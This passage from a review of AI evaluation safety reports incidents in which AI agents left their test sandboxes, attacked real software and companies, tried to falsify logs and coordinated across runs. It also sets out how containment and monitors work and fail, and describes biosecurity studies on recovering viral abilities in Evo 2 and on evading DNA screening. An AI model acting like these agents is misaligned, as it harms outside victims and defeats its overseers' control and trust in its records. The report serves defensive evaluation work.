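Experiments that change one factor at a time suggest that the test and the model both contributed. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the exercise was the same, the difference came from the models. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction came from changing the instructions and software around a model, which suggests that the test setup contributed too. OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training. Complex cheating and the more serious kinds of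 unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and training had sometimes rewarded them.

Anthropic now believes both that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents and that Claude should behave well even when isolation fails. This seems right, and the dispute over the "real" cause matters less than it first appears, because fixing either the test or the model could have prevented much of the harm.

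Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident cannot show how often the newer models would take harmful actions against a real company, because they took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's tests before release had also not revealed misalignment this severe.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. AISI published some of its prompts, and Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. METR spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed on seven questions to investigate, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR judged that, apart from the omissions its report points out, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and could not run the main model itself.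 It stands by its findings, but acknowledged that while drafting and editing the report it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with wider access.

In August AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it described the evidence as mixed. Its follow-up of 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the open-source project and draws wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight. Judging by the title, AISI now considers the episode an alignment failure, a firmer position than it took in August.

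Mythos 5 is not the only model to behave this way. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (code that other people's systems rely on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's own test had suggested an improvement, since it recorded no attempts by Astra to compromise the infrastructure around a hacking task. The two tests look for different actions, so both results may be correct. A developer that trains a model not to repeat one incident still has to test whether it would cause other kinds.

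## Containment and monitoring of dangerous tests

After the incidents, all three organisations stopped some of their hacking tests while they changed how they ran them. AISI paused its highest-risk tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reported that Anthropic paused testing by outside organisations and, briefly, its own. The outside tests have since restarted with new requirements for the organisations that run them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. In late August, OpenAI was slowly resuming some research, while other research still needed further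 security upgrades.

AISI now advises testers to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do if it tried. The steps below are in the order an evaluator would take them.

### Before the run

Testers first decide whether the agent needs the internet. AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber ranges by default. It now requires staff to justify access each time, and is building finer network controls into the ranges, like those it already used in its other tests. If an agent needs only a few known tools, it can get them from a local copy. OpenAI uses technical controls to keep its high-risk work off the internet, and offers a service with stored copies of web content for tasks that need it. Other research projects can use this service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

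Next, testers check every network path out of the test. Anthropic and Irregular had an open connection that neither had checked for. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection, but they could reach a shared internal service that did. Testers therefore have to list the systems an agent can reach and the systems those can reach. If an outside company built the environment, the developer has to check that company's work too. Anthropic has promised to check its suppliers more rigorously.

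Containment can fail even after a known gap is fixed. Before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found and stopped giving new research work a shared password. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI is now putting two separate layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. It is also developing tools that use its own models to check regularly for gaps, because routine changes to a system can accidentally open new ones.

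Two layers of containment help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one escape attempt in 100 and the failures are independent, an agent gets past both in one attempt in 10,000. But if an agent can also bypass both layers through a shared service in one attempt in 500, escapes will be about 21 times as frequent. Isolating or replacing shared services, which OpenAI is also doing, could therefore help more than adding a third layer.

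The instructions should specify which systems are in scope and which are not. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if its prompt had specified this. AISI's agents went beyond a list of permitted networks, so testers cannot rely on instructions alone. But written limits also help the people watching a run, who can compare an agent's actions with them instead of debating what the task allowed.

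Finally, testers confirm that each task can be solved as intended, a check AISI has added. OpenAI traced the start of its agents' message board to faulty training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open without the internet. It kept looking for a solution and tried to break through the shared service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a similar task left a note asking other agents to upload it.

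Once testers have set the network limits, they should check that the task can still be completed, since cutting off the internet can make a fair task impossible. The surest way to check is to have a person complete the task inside the restricted environment. OpenAI runs too many training tasks to guarantee that every one works, so it is also rewarding its models during training for asking for clarification or stopping when a task is broken.

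### During and after the run

General security tools can miss an agent's misbehaviour or detect it late, as happened at AISI. Testers therefore also use monitors built for agents, usually an AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning as it works. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers tool use in other work. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which raise an alarm when an agent strays into them.

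A monitor needs records that the agent cannot change. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records during the July tests, but OpenAI found no case where this altered the logs its graders and monitors saw. Reading an agent's reasoning works only while that reasoning remains informative. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening. Network alarms are a useful second line of defence because they do not depend on what a model writes.

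Testers also have to decide in advance who can stop a run and how quickly. Under a new rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It is developing tools to halt every run of a given task or type of agent at once, which would have helped in July, when agents in separate runs were working together.

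Even a prompt response can come too late. If notification and decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent has an hour to act. Harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 published reached real systems within an hour. Testers need a control that blocks such actions before they happen. AISI wants its live monitoring to block actions as well as flag them.

After the run, testers review the transcripts for anything the live monitors missed. AISI investigated its July incident by combining automated scanning with expert review, and it is auditing its older tests for similar behaviour. It has also released Transect, a free tool that it says helps reviewers decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

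If the agent has affected anyone outside the test environment, the testers have to tell them quickly, because victims who have not noticed an intrusion will not know to replace stolen passwords. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations the following Monday. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had approached.

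In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency published guidance listing ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). OpenAI's hasty restart in July shows why recovery belongs on the list. OpenAI now plans to specify who may approve restarting a run as well as who may stop one.

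The American practices are voluntary. Britain's AISI likewise says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but hopes shared practices could later inform formal standards. For now, the quality of containment depends largely on how much each developer is willing to spend on it and how long each is willing to delay its tests.

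### What each elicitation choice adds

The table lists five common ways of getting a model's best performance and the dangers each adds. The limits come from recent changes at OpenAI and AISI, and are not identical at the two organizations.

| Elicitation choice | Hazard it adds | Limit now used | What the limit may cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Nothing in the model's usual filters stops an attack on a real system | Stronger isolation, with live monitoring of actions and reasoning | Little, unless the monitor interrupts legitimate steps |
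| Open internet | The agent can reach real people and companies | Access only with a justification, through approved destinations or stored copies | The agent may lack tools and information that an attacker would have |
| Long runs | More time to probe the environment and drift from the task | Live alerts, with a pause when staff cannot rule out a real problem | A pause may cut off a success that would have come late |
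| Hard tasks | A stuck agent looks for a way around the task | Checks that the intended route works; training models to stop when a task is broken | The hardest tasks may drop out, and a model may give up on one it could have solved |
| Many agents | Agents share discoveries and draw each other into misconduct | No shared passwords, and alarms for unauthorised contact between runs | The test may understate what an attacker could do with a coordinated team |

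Some of these limits make a test more accurate. Testers learn nothing about a model's hacking ability from an impossible task, however long the agent works on it. When agents in separate runs share answers, a score doesn't show what one agent can do alone. A tester who wants to measure teamwork can give the agents an official channel and record everything sent through it. OpenAI already trains some models to work together through such a tool.

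The limit on hard tasks is more difficult to apply at the highest levels of ability. A developer trying to detect a "Critical" hacking model needs tasks that few or no experts can do, but the surest proof that a task is solvable is an existing solution. Testers can build a task around a flaw whose solution they already know and keep that solution private. They can't confirm solvability this way when a task requires the model to find something nobody has found before, so such tasks call for the strictest isolation.

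AISI's experiments showed that a low cap on computing time would greatly understate hacking ability. The long-run limit avoids such a cap. Testers can also cut the number of long runs. According to AISI, its free tool optstop continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are already precise or stable. This saves money and gives an agent fewer chances to misbehave.

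### Evidence that the limits work

OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce infrastructure attacks during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, the largest effect measured. Its technical report gives a similar figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The comparison was with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI had used for testing research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

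A 100-fold reduction may still leave too many attempts. If the same reduction applied to OpenAI's separate test on hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would make an attempt in 0.56 per cent of runs, or about one in 180, instead of 56 per cent. A tester who ran each of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks once should then expect about one attempt. Testers therefore still need isolation that holds when an agent tests it, even if better instructions make that less likely.

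The result is most useful for deciding which safeguards to remove during a test. Testers have to switch off filters that block hacking, but they have less reason to remove instructions to stay within the task, or a second model that checks risky commands before they run. OpenAI's products have all three safeguards, but the July tests ran without them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the checking model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Before adopting the instructions or the checking model, a tester should compare scores on legitimate tasks with and without them. If the scores barely change, there is little reason to test without these safeguards.

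OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop every run, but a replay can't show whether the people on call would have acted on the alarm. In June, staff investigated a genuine alarm and let the test continue.

Both findings are retrospective and come from the developer whose controls failed. For its investigation, OpenAI used what it already knew about the incident to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitor's results on that incident may therefore overstate how well it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

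AISI's shutdown came within about an hour of its alert, but this is evidence from only one real emergency. Drills would provide stronger evidence. Testers could plant a known type of misconduct in a harmless run, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long the staff take to stop it. OpenAI is adding automated checks of whether its controls work, which would cover part of this. Evidence from drills accumulates slowly. By the rule of three, a team that caught the planted misconduct in all 30 drills could still be missing about one case in ten.

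### Does a safe test understate ability?

An attacker with a stolen or jailbroken model will have internet access, plenty of time and no monitoring. A test without these conditions may produce a low score because of its restrictions. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Several methods can reduce, but not eliminate, the conflict between realism and safety.

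Testers can simulate the outside world. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The agents could call tools to send money or messages, but the tools only imitated those actions. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test somewhat less realistic, but say it helped avoid unexpected effects on the real world. They also considered having a language model invent each tool's reply, which is more flexible, but chose fixed tools because the model's replies would have varied from run to run.

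Imitations of real systems work well for testing fraud, where testers mainly need to see whether the agent tries to send the money. They work less well for testing hacking, because an imitation contains only the weaknesses its designers put in or overlooked. The test may therefore miss an agent's ability to find a new route into a real system. Local copies of real software are better because they have the same flaws as the original. An isolated network of these copies can preserve much of the technical difficulty, but not the human targets or the vast amount of information online.

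Testers can estimate how much a restriction lowers a model's score by applying it to an older, weaker model whose behaviour they know. Suppose that model solves 30 per cent of a set of tasks with the internet and 24 per cent with local copies, a loss of a fifth. If a new model scores 40 per cent under the same restrictions and loses the same share, its unrestricted score would be 50 per cent. If the developer's safety margin requires it to act above 45 per cent, it should act, even though the measured score is only 40. The correction may be too small, because a more capable model can often make better use of a tool, but it is better than treating the restricted score as the model's full ability.

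Testers can widen a model's permissions in stages. The model starts with no internet access and a modest budget, and testers review the transcripts before allowing longer runs or a few approved outside services. They go further only if the extra access could change the release decision. If a model has already crossed the threshold offline, giving it internet access adds danger and cannot change that conclusion.

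Good behaviour at one stage is weak evidence of good behaviour at the next, because an agent without internet access has had no chance to misuse it. Testing in stages limits the harm from unexpected behaviour early on, but testers need the same monitoring and the same power to stop a run at every stage.

Testers can reduce the conflict further by measuring capability and behaviour separately. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American research institute CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. A model that obediently helps a criminal, for example, is dangerous but not misaligned. To learn whether a model can break into a network, testers need difficult targets and a large budget, and they need to turn the hacking filters off. To learn whether it would attack someone without permission, they need to give it a tempting opportunity,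 which they can simulate, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September.

A model that recognises a simulated test of behaviour may act differently in a real system. The risks from strong abilities and loss of control can also combine, and CSIS describes the Hugging Face break-in as a case in which they multiplied the danger. A developer therefore has to consider the results of ability and behaviour tests together when deciding how much isolation the next test needs.

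Sometimes a developer will still be unable to tell whether a low score reflects the model or the test's restrictions. The developer can allow for an understated score with a wider safety margin and bear most of the burden itself, whereas an escaped agent may attack companies and programmers who never agreed to take part. If the developer still can't tell whether the model is dangerous, even with a wide margin, it can assume the worst and add safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

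## Studies of biological and chemical models

Anthropic could add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it controlled how customers reached the model. The developers of biological models have often put the files online for anyone to download. Testing a system and comparing the result with a threshold works well only under four conditions:

- Testers can name the dangerous ability precisely enough to recognise it.
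- They have a way to bring out the system's best performance.
- They can find a safe substitute task that predicts success on the dangerous one.
- Someone controls the system's release and can restrict or delay it.

A language model tested for hacking comes close to meeting all four conditions. Testers can name a kind of target, give the model a large computing budget and run it on a simulated network, and the company can keep the model on its own servers if the results are alarming. Biological and chemical models fall short on every condition, to varying degrees.

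### How these models differ from chatbots

A biological design model takes part of a DNA or protein sequence and continues it, scores it or predicts what a change would do. Chemical models propose new molecules or predict properties such as toxicity. Neither kind takes requests in words, so developers have to limit the training data, filter what users enter or restrict access instead of training the models to refuse.

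The users of biological and chemical models are mostly scientists who can judge the output. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black recall in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers at first expected chatbots to "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological models to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. Halstead argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological models may pose a greater risk than chatbots and will probably need their own rules. Uplift trials with novices, the main kind of trial for chatbots, provide little evidence of what an expert could do with a biological model.

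Biological models can also be cheap to build. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months. Training models this cheap takes far less computing power than the thresholds set in European and Californian law. The data cost far more than the training, since AlphaFold 2 learned from a public collection of protein structures that took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to assemble.

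### Naming the dangerous ability

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises a survey of 57 leading biological AI tools, which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, carried out for their Global Risk Index. The assessors rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and several of these could help predict mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. They rated another 15 "Amber", meaning they need closer case-by-case review. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) lists the development of new pathogens and ways around existing countermeasures among the possible harms.

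The index shows that specialists can name the abilities they fear. It is less useful for setting a threshold because it rates a tool's potential for misuse, not the best performance an expert could get from it. RAND itself calls existing assessments mostly static and descriptive.

These abilities also have good uses that are hard to separate from the bad ones. For example, vaccine designers and attackers both want to know which mutations would help a virus evade immunity. By contrast, few customers have a legitimate reason to break into someone else's power grid.

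Choosing a passing score is even harder. A company can compare a chatbot's answers with those of virologists, but no virologist can rank thousands of mutations by eye. Testers therefore compare biological models with other software, which shows whether a model is better than existing tools but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to help an attacker.

### Taking viral data out of Evo 2

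The most thorough attempts to bring out a biological model's hidden abilities concern Evo 2, which was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They then publicly released the model's parameters, code and training data.

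Brixi and colleagues checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned. When the team tried to make the model produce proteins from pathogenic viruses, the results were "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog's account of the version published in *Nature* in 2026.

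These checks covered only the model as released, but anyone who downloads Evo 2 can train it further on public viral data. Two groups measured how much ability this training restored.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and kept 12 others for testing. They also trained a control version on 181 viruses that infect only bacteria, to check whether training on viruses of any kind would have been enough.

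Their main measure was perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next letter of a sequence. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each letter equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. On the 12 unseen viruses, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version trained on human viruses. The typical probability given to the correct letter therefore rose from about 26 per cent in the original model to 28 per cent in the trained version. The difference between the trained version and the control was not statistically significant. On the viruses used in training, the trained version's perplexity fell to 2.16, but some of that gain may be memorisation.

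Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help a virus evade antibodies, using a virus absent from all its training. Given one mutation that does this and one that does not, the fine-tuned model would rank them correctly 59 per cent of the time. The original and control models did no better than chance, while a specialised public tool scored 80 per cent.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of tests in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They trained Evo 2 on groups of related viruses and held some back. When the held-back virus was a close relative of the others, the model predicted it as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training, after less than an hour of computing on one high-end chip. The training helped much less with more distant relatives, reducing perplexity by about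 20 per cent in one family of viruses and hardly at all in another.

Wei and colleagues then compared the model's scores with laboratory measurements of about 156,000 mutations. After about 29 hours of computing on one chip, the average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not removed viral data.

They got nearly the same result without any fine-tuning by probing the model, which means fitting a simple formula to its internal activations. This gave a correlation of 0.159. Brixi and colleagues had found no correlation because they had looked only at the model's output. The biological model therefore had an elicitation gap even before anyone added viruses back to its training data.

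Probing can exaggerate what a model contains, because the formula also learns from the examples used to fit it. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an ordinary language model not trained on DNA sequences. That model reached about 0.10, which means that much of the apparent ability did not depend on Evo 2's training.

| Ability tested | Evo 2 as released | After fine-tuning | Comparison |
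|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting unseen human viruses (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 for the control |
| Picking out mutations that evade antibodies (chance is 0.5) | about 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| Ranking the effects of mutations, from the model's scores (correlation) | 0.034 | 0.164 | similar for an unfiltered protein model |
| Ranking the effects of mutations, by probing (correlation) | 0.159 | little change | about 0.10 for a language model |
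| Predicting how deadly a virus strain is, by probing (correlation) | 0.46 | about 0.48 | about 0.26 for a language model |

The restored abilities are weak. The correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in how the mutations rank, and the correlation of 0.46, from tests on one type of virus, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in deadliness. Wei and colleagues write that their findings do not directly indicate a real-world threat. But they agree with Black and colleagues that removing data is not a dependable safeguard by itself, including for much stronger models.

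These figures are also lower bounds. Limited resources restricted Black and colleagues to a version that reads much shorter stretches of DNA at once, and neither group tested whether the fine-tuned models could generate a working virus. Computing budgets may matter here, as they do in hacking. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 got better at one harmless design task when they used more computing time to search among its outputs.

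Black and colleagues doubt that perplexity is the right measure. A failed medicine is expensive for a company, but an attacker can tolerate many failures. A model that predicts poorly on average but has a small chance of producing something viable and entirely new could therefore be more worrying than one that predicts known viruses well. Black and colleagues want "rule-out" tests, designed to show with enough confidence that a model lacks a harmful ability, and ideally usable on many models.

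### A test that produced hazardous information

The best-known experiment on a chemical model used the dangerous task itself rather than a substitute. Ekins presents the work in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, and he, Fabio Urbina and two co-authors published it in 2022. A Swiss government laboratory had invited their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's software normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but for the talk the researchers had it look for them.

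In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' target. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The known weapons had not been in the training data, so their appearance is some evidence that the method works. It does not show how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could make them.

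The list was itself an information hazard. The researchers left details of their method out of the paper, though reviewers could see them. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the result a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) called the alarm unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. Ekins himself later asked whether the work should have been done, and he now recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting such research.

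Von Csefalvay's objection weakens the case for the experiment as well as the case for alarm. If new agents would add little to the danger from old ones, a list of new agents had little value as a warning. No release decision depended on the result either. The researchers could probably have made their main point, that a design tool's purpose is easy to reverse, with a harmless property that drug developers usually avoid. But a harmless example would have drawn far less attention, and Ekins credits the publication with getting more people to engage with the problem.

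### Testing the screening of redesigned proteins

Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous requests with software that mostly compares each order with known hazardous sequences. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its predicted shape stays much the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues took a safer approach by testing whether the software would flag sequences rewritten this way.

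Thousands of the rewritten sequences got through the screening software. The team worked with DNA synthesis companies on a patch that caught 97 per cent of them, according to the review *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. An attacker would gain less from repeated attempts here than when hacking a copied program, because the company may investigate a customer whose order the software flags.

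In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut 5,505 sequences, most of them rewritten, into roughly 700,000 fragments. American guidance from 2024 called for screening software to recognise hazardous fragments of 200 DNA letters and recommended lowering that to 50 by October 2026. Two of the four tools did well on fragments as short as about 50 letters without changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on their earlier results. The sample consisted mainly of redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already detected when whole, so the test does not cover those that escape detection altogether.

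Both studies measured a safeguard instead of a dangerous ability. Testing whether software flags a sequence doesn't require making the protein, so the researchers did all the work on computers. This was safer, but it meant that neither study could establish whether the proteins the software missed would have had any biological effect. Wittmann and colleagues also kept the hazardous data from their follow-up out of the public paper. Other scientists can apply for it through a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, an arrangement similar to the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers.

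### From a computer score to a working molecule

A protein design that scores well on a computer can still fail when it is made. Cells may produce too little of the protein, the protein may clump together, or its core may pack badly, as the review *Protein Design Enters the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains. Even the best newly designed enzymes usually need rounds of laboratory improvement before they work as fast as natural ones. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that only laboratory tests can establish whether a designed protein or molecule functions.

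*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. The team used AI tools to rewrite the proteins, then made the new versions and tested whether they still worked. Many designs with the right predicted shape had lost their activity. The team concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and evaded screening. Heavier rewriting makes a protein harder to recognise but also more likely to stop working.

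This is the best available evidence that the weakness in screening was less dangerous than it looked, but it is becoming dated. A revised abstract of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* limits the conclusion to common design models in use in early 2024. Ikonomova and colleagues offer their test proteins as a benchmark so that others can repeat the work on newer models, though they warn that doing so takes a great deal of time, skill and money.

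The cost of laboratory work limits what testers can conclude when a model's designs fail. Suppose a model designs 1,000 versions of a harmless protein that all look right on a computer, and a laboratory makes 30 of them, chosen at random. If none works, the success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent by the rule of three, or 100 working versions among the 1,000. The laboratory would need to make and test about 3,000 designs without a success to lower that limit to one in a thousand. Testers can put 3,000 questions to a chatbot far more cheaply.

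Even 3,000 failures would be evidence only about the harmless protein. A toxin might tolerate changes better or worse, and testing this directly would mean making altered toxins, which the substitute was meant to avoid. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by choosing harmless proteins that closely resemble the dangerous ones, but a method that works on a closer match would also be more useful to someone who wanted to redesign a toxin.

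The problem is worse for whole viruses. In April 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* pointed out that nobody had made any of Evo 2's genomes and tested them in living cells. By August 2026, Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* was reporting on viruses designed with models of this kind, so an assessment based on the earlier article would have gone out of date in little more than a year.

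Viruses that infect only bacteria are a safe substitute for human viruses in these tests, but a model's skill with them may be a poor guide to its skill with human viruses. In Black and colleagues' experiment, after training on bacterial viruses, the model was no better than chance at identifying mutations that evade human antibodies. A model's failure to design a working bacterial virus would be somewhat reassuring about its general skill, but success would not show that it could design a human virus.

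The need for laboratory work also slows attackers, who have to make their designs to find out which ones work. At present, this protects the public more than any safeguard inside the models. That protection will weaken if automated laboratories let people make and test many designs, which Righetti and colleagues consider possible.

### Language models that operate biological tools

Agents are removing some of the differences between chatbots and biological models. A person who cannot use a protein design tool can ask a language model to run it. In a RAND study, researchers asked language models which biological tool suited a given job, then set them toy tasks, such as navigating a tool's code and running basic operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concludes from recent tests that agents can already do these early steps with several tools,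 which may reduce the expertise users need.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests language models on protein design itself. The paper withholds the pathogen, the target properties and the scoring method so that the benchmark would not serve as instructions. It found that leading models can look up the relevant information, identify the right tool and use it directly.

Agents can also modify biological models. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat Black and colleagues' result in a weekend for about $760, and the agent never refused. Righetti and colleagues caution that Lukosiute knew machine learning and could draw on published work that Black had lacked, and that there was no comparison group without AI. They chose a model that other public tools already outperform, and before publishing they showed a draft to AI companies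 and government institutes and offered to delay publication.

These results change what testers need to measure, because a biological model that only a specialist can operate may deserve a low risk rating only until a widely available agent can operate it. The model's developer cannot foresee every such agent, and agent developers cannot test their agents with every biological model. Black and colleagues call this the "daisy-chain" problem, in which each tool looks safe alone but the output of one feeds the next. Righetti and colleagues want language model companies to test whether their agents can modify or build dangerous biological models, as well as use them. That would give part of the decision to companies that already have thresholds, safety staff and control over access.

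### Who could apply a threshold

Few developers of biological tools have such arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It also found that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open. These shares match the Global Risk Index, which rates 13 of 57 tools Red, and would mean that eight of the 13 are fully open. More than 100 researchers have endorsed testing models for biosecurity risks before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers have done so for fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases. Evo 2's developers did test it for these risks before release.

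Most proposals try to give somebody control over how biological tools are used. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, has proposed "managed access", in which developers assign each tool a risk level, offer different tiers of access and check that users are legitimate. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* presents this as a way to reduce misuse while keeping the tools' benefits. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a filter the organisation has developed to check what users enter into protein design tools. Both measures require the developer to run the model as a service or choose who may download it.

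RAND has proposed a method for scoring modifications to viruses. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, it covers five viral functions, including which hosts a virus infects and how it spreads, and scores how severe a modification could be and how much skill someone would need to make it with AI. RAND suggests that governments could use these scores to set regulatory red lines and conditions for federal funding. The skill scores would need frequent revision because AI agents keep reducing the skill required.

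RAND is also building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear, with summaries for the public and fuller assessments for trusted government users. Developers will be able to enter a model's characteristics and their release plans into a calculator and get an estimate of the risk. RAND says the estimate will not be a safety certificate. A developer who gets a worrying estimate can still publish the model.

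Other proposals control access to data and DNA rather than to the model itself. Righetti and colleagues support a system of "Biosecurity Data Levels", under which researchers would have to prove their identity and get approval to use the most concerning new datasets. They also want governments to require DNA companies to screen orders. The review *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* supports controls at the DNA-ordering stage, arguing that design software poses no risk until somebody produces the protein.

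| Where the control applies | Who would exercise it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for one model | The developer | Others can put public data back by fine-tuning |
| Access to the model | The developer | Ineffective once anyone can download the files |
| New hazardous datasets | Researchers, funders and governments | Does not cover data that is already public |
| Public funding | Governments | Does not reach developers who need no public money |
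| DNA orders | DNA synthesis companies | May miss designs unlike any known hazard |

Control over new data looks the most promising of these for future models. If the most dangerous abilities depend on unpublished laboratory measurements, a developer cannot give a model those abilities by hiring better programmers or using a coding agent. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but are uncertain, because a small dataset might be enough for a narrow and harmful task.

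DNA screening applies whatever model the customer used, including an open one that nobody tested. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that the main American list contains only 63 regulated agents and toxins, and predicts that list-based screening will miss future AI-generated sequences that match none of them. Wittmann and colleagues think today's design models mostly cannot produce working proteins different enough to evade the updated software. They want new methods that predict what a sequence does, but say none is ready for use.

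Screening DNA orders doesn't prevent people from making toxic chemicals, because they don't need to order DNA to make them. For chemical models, Ekins recommends controlling access through an online service, keeping a waiting list for new users and having a person oversee the software. A company can do all of this with software it keeps private, but the program that generated the 40,000 molecules was similar to open-source software already available to anyone.

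## Image generators, driving systems and robots

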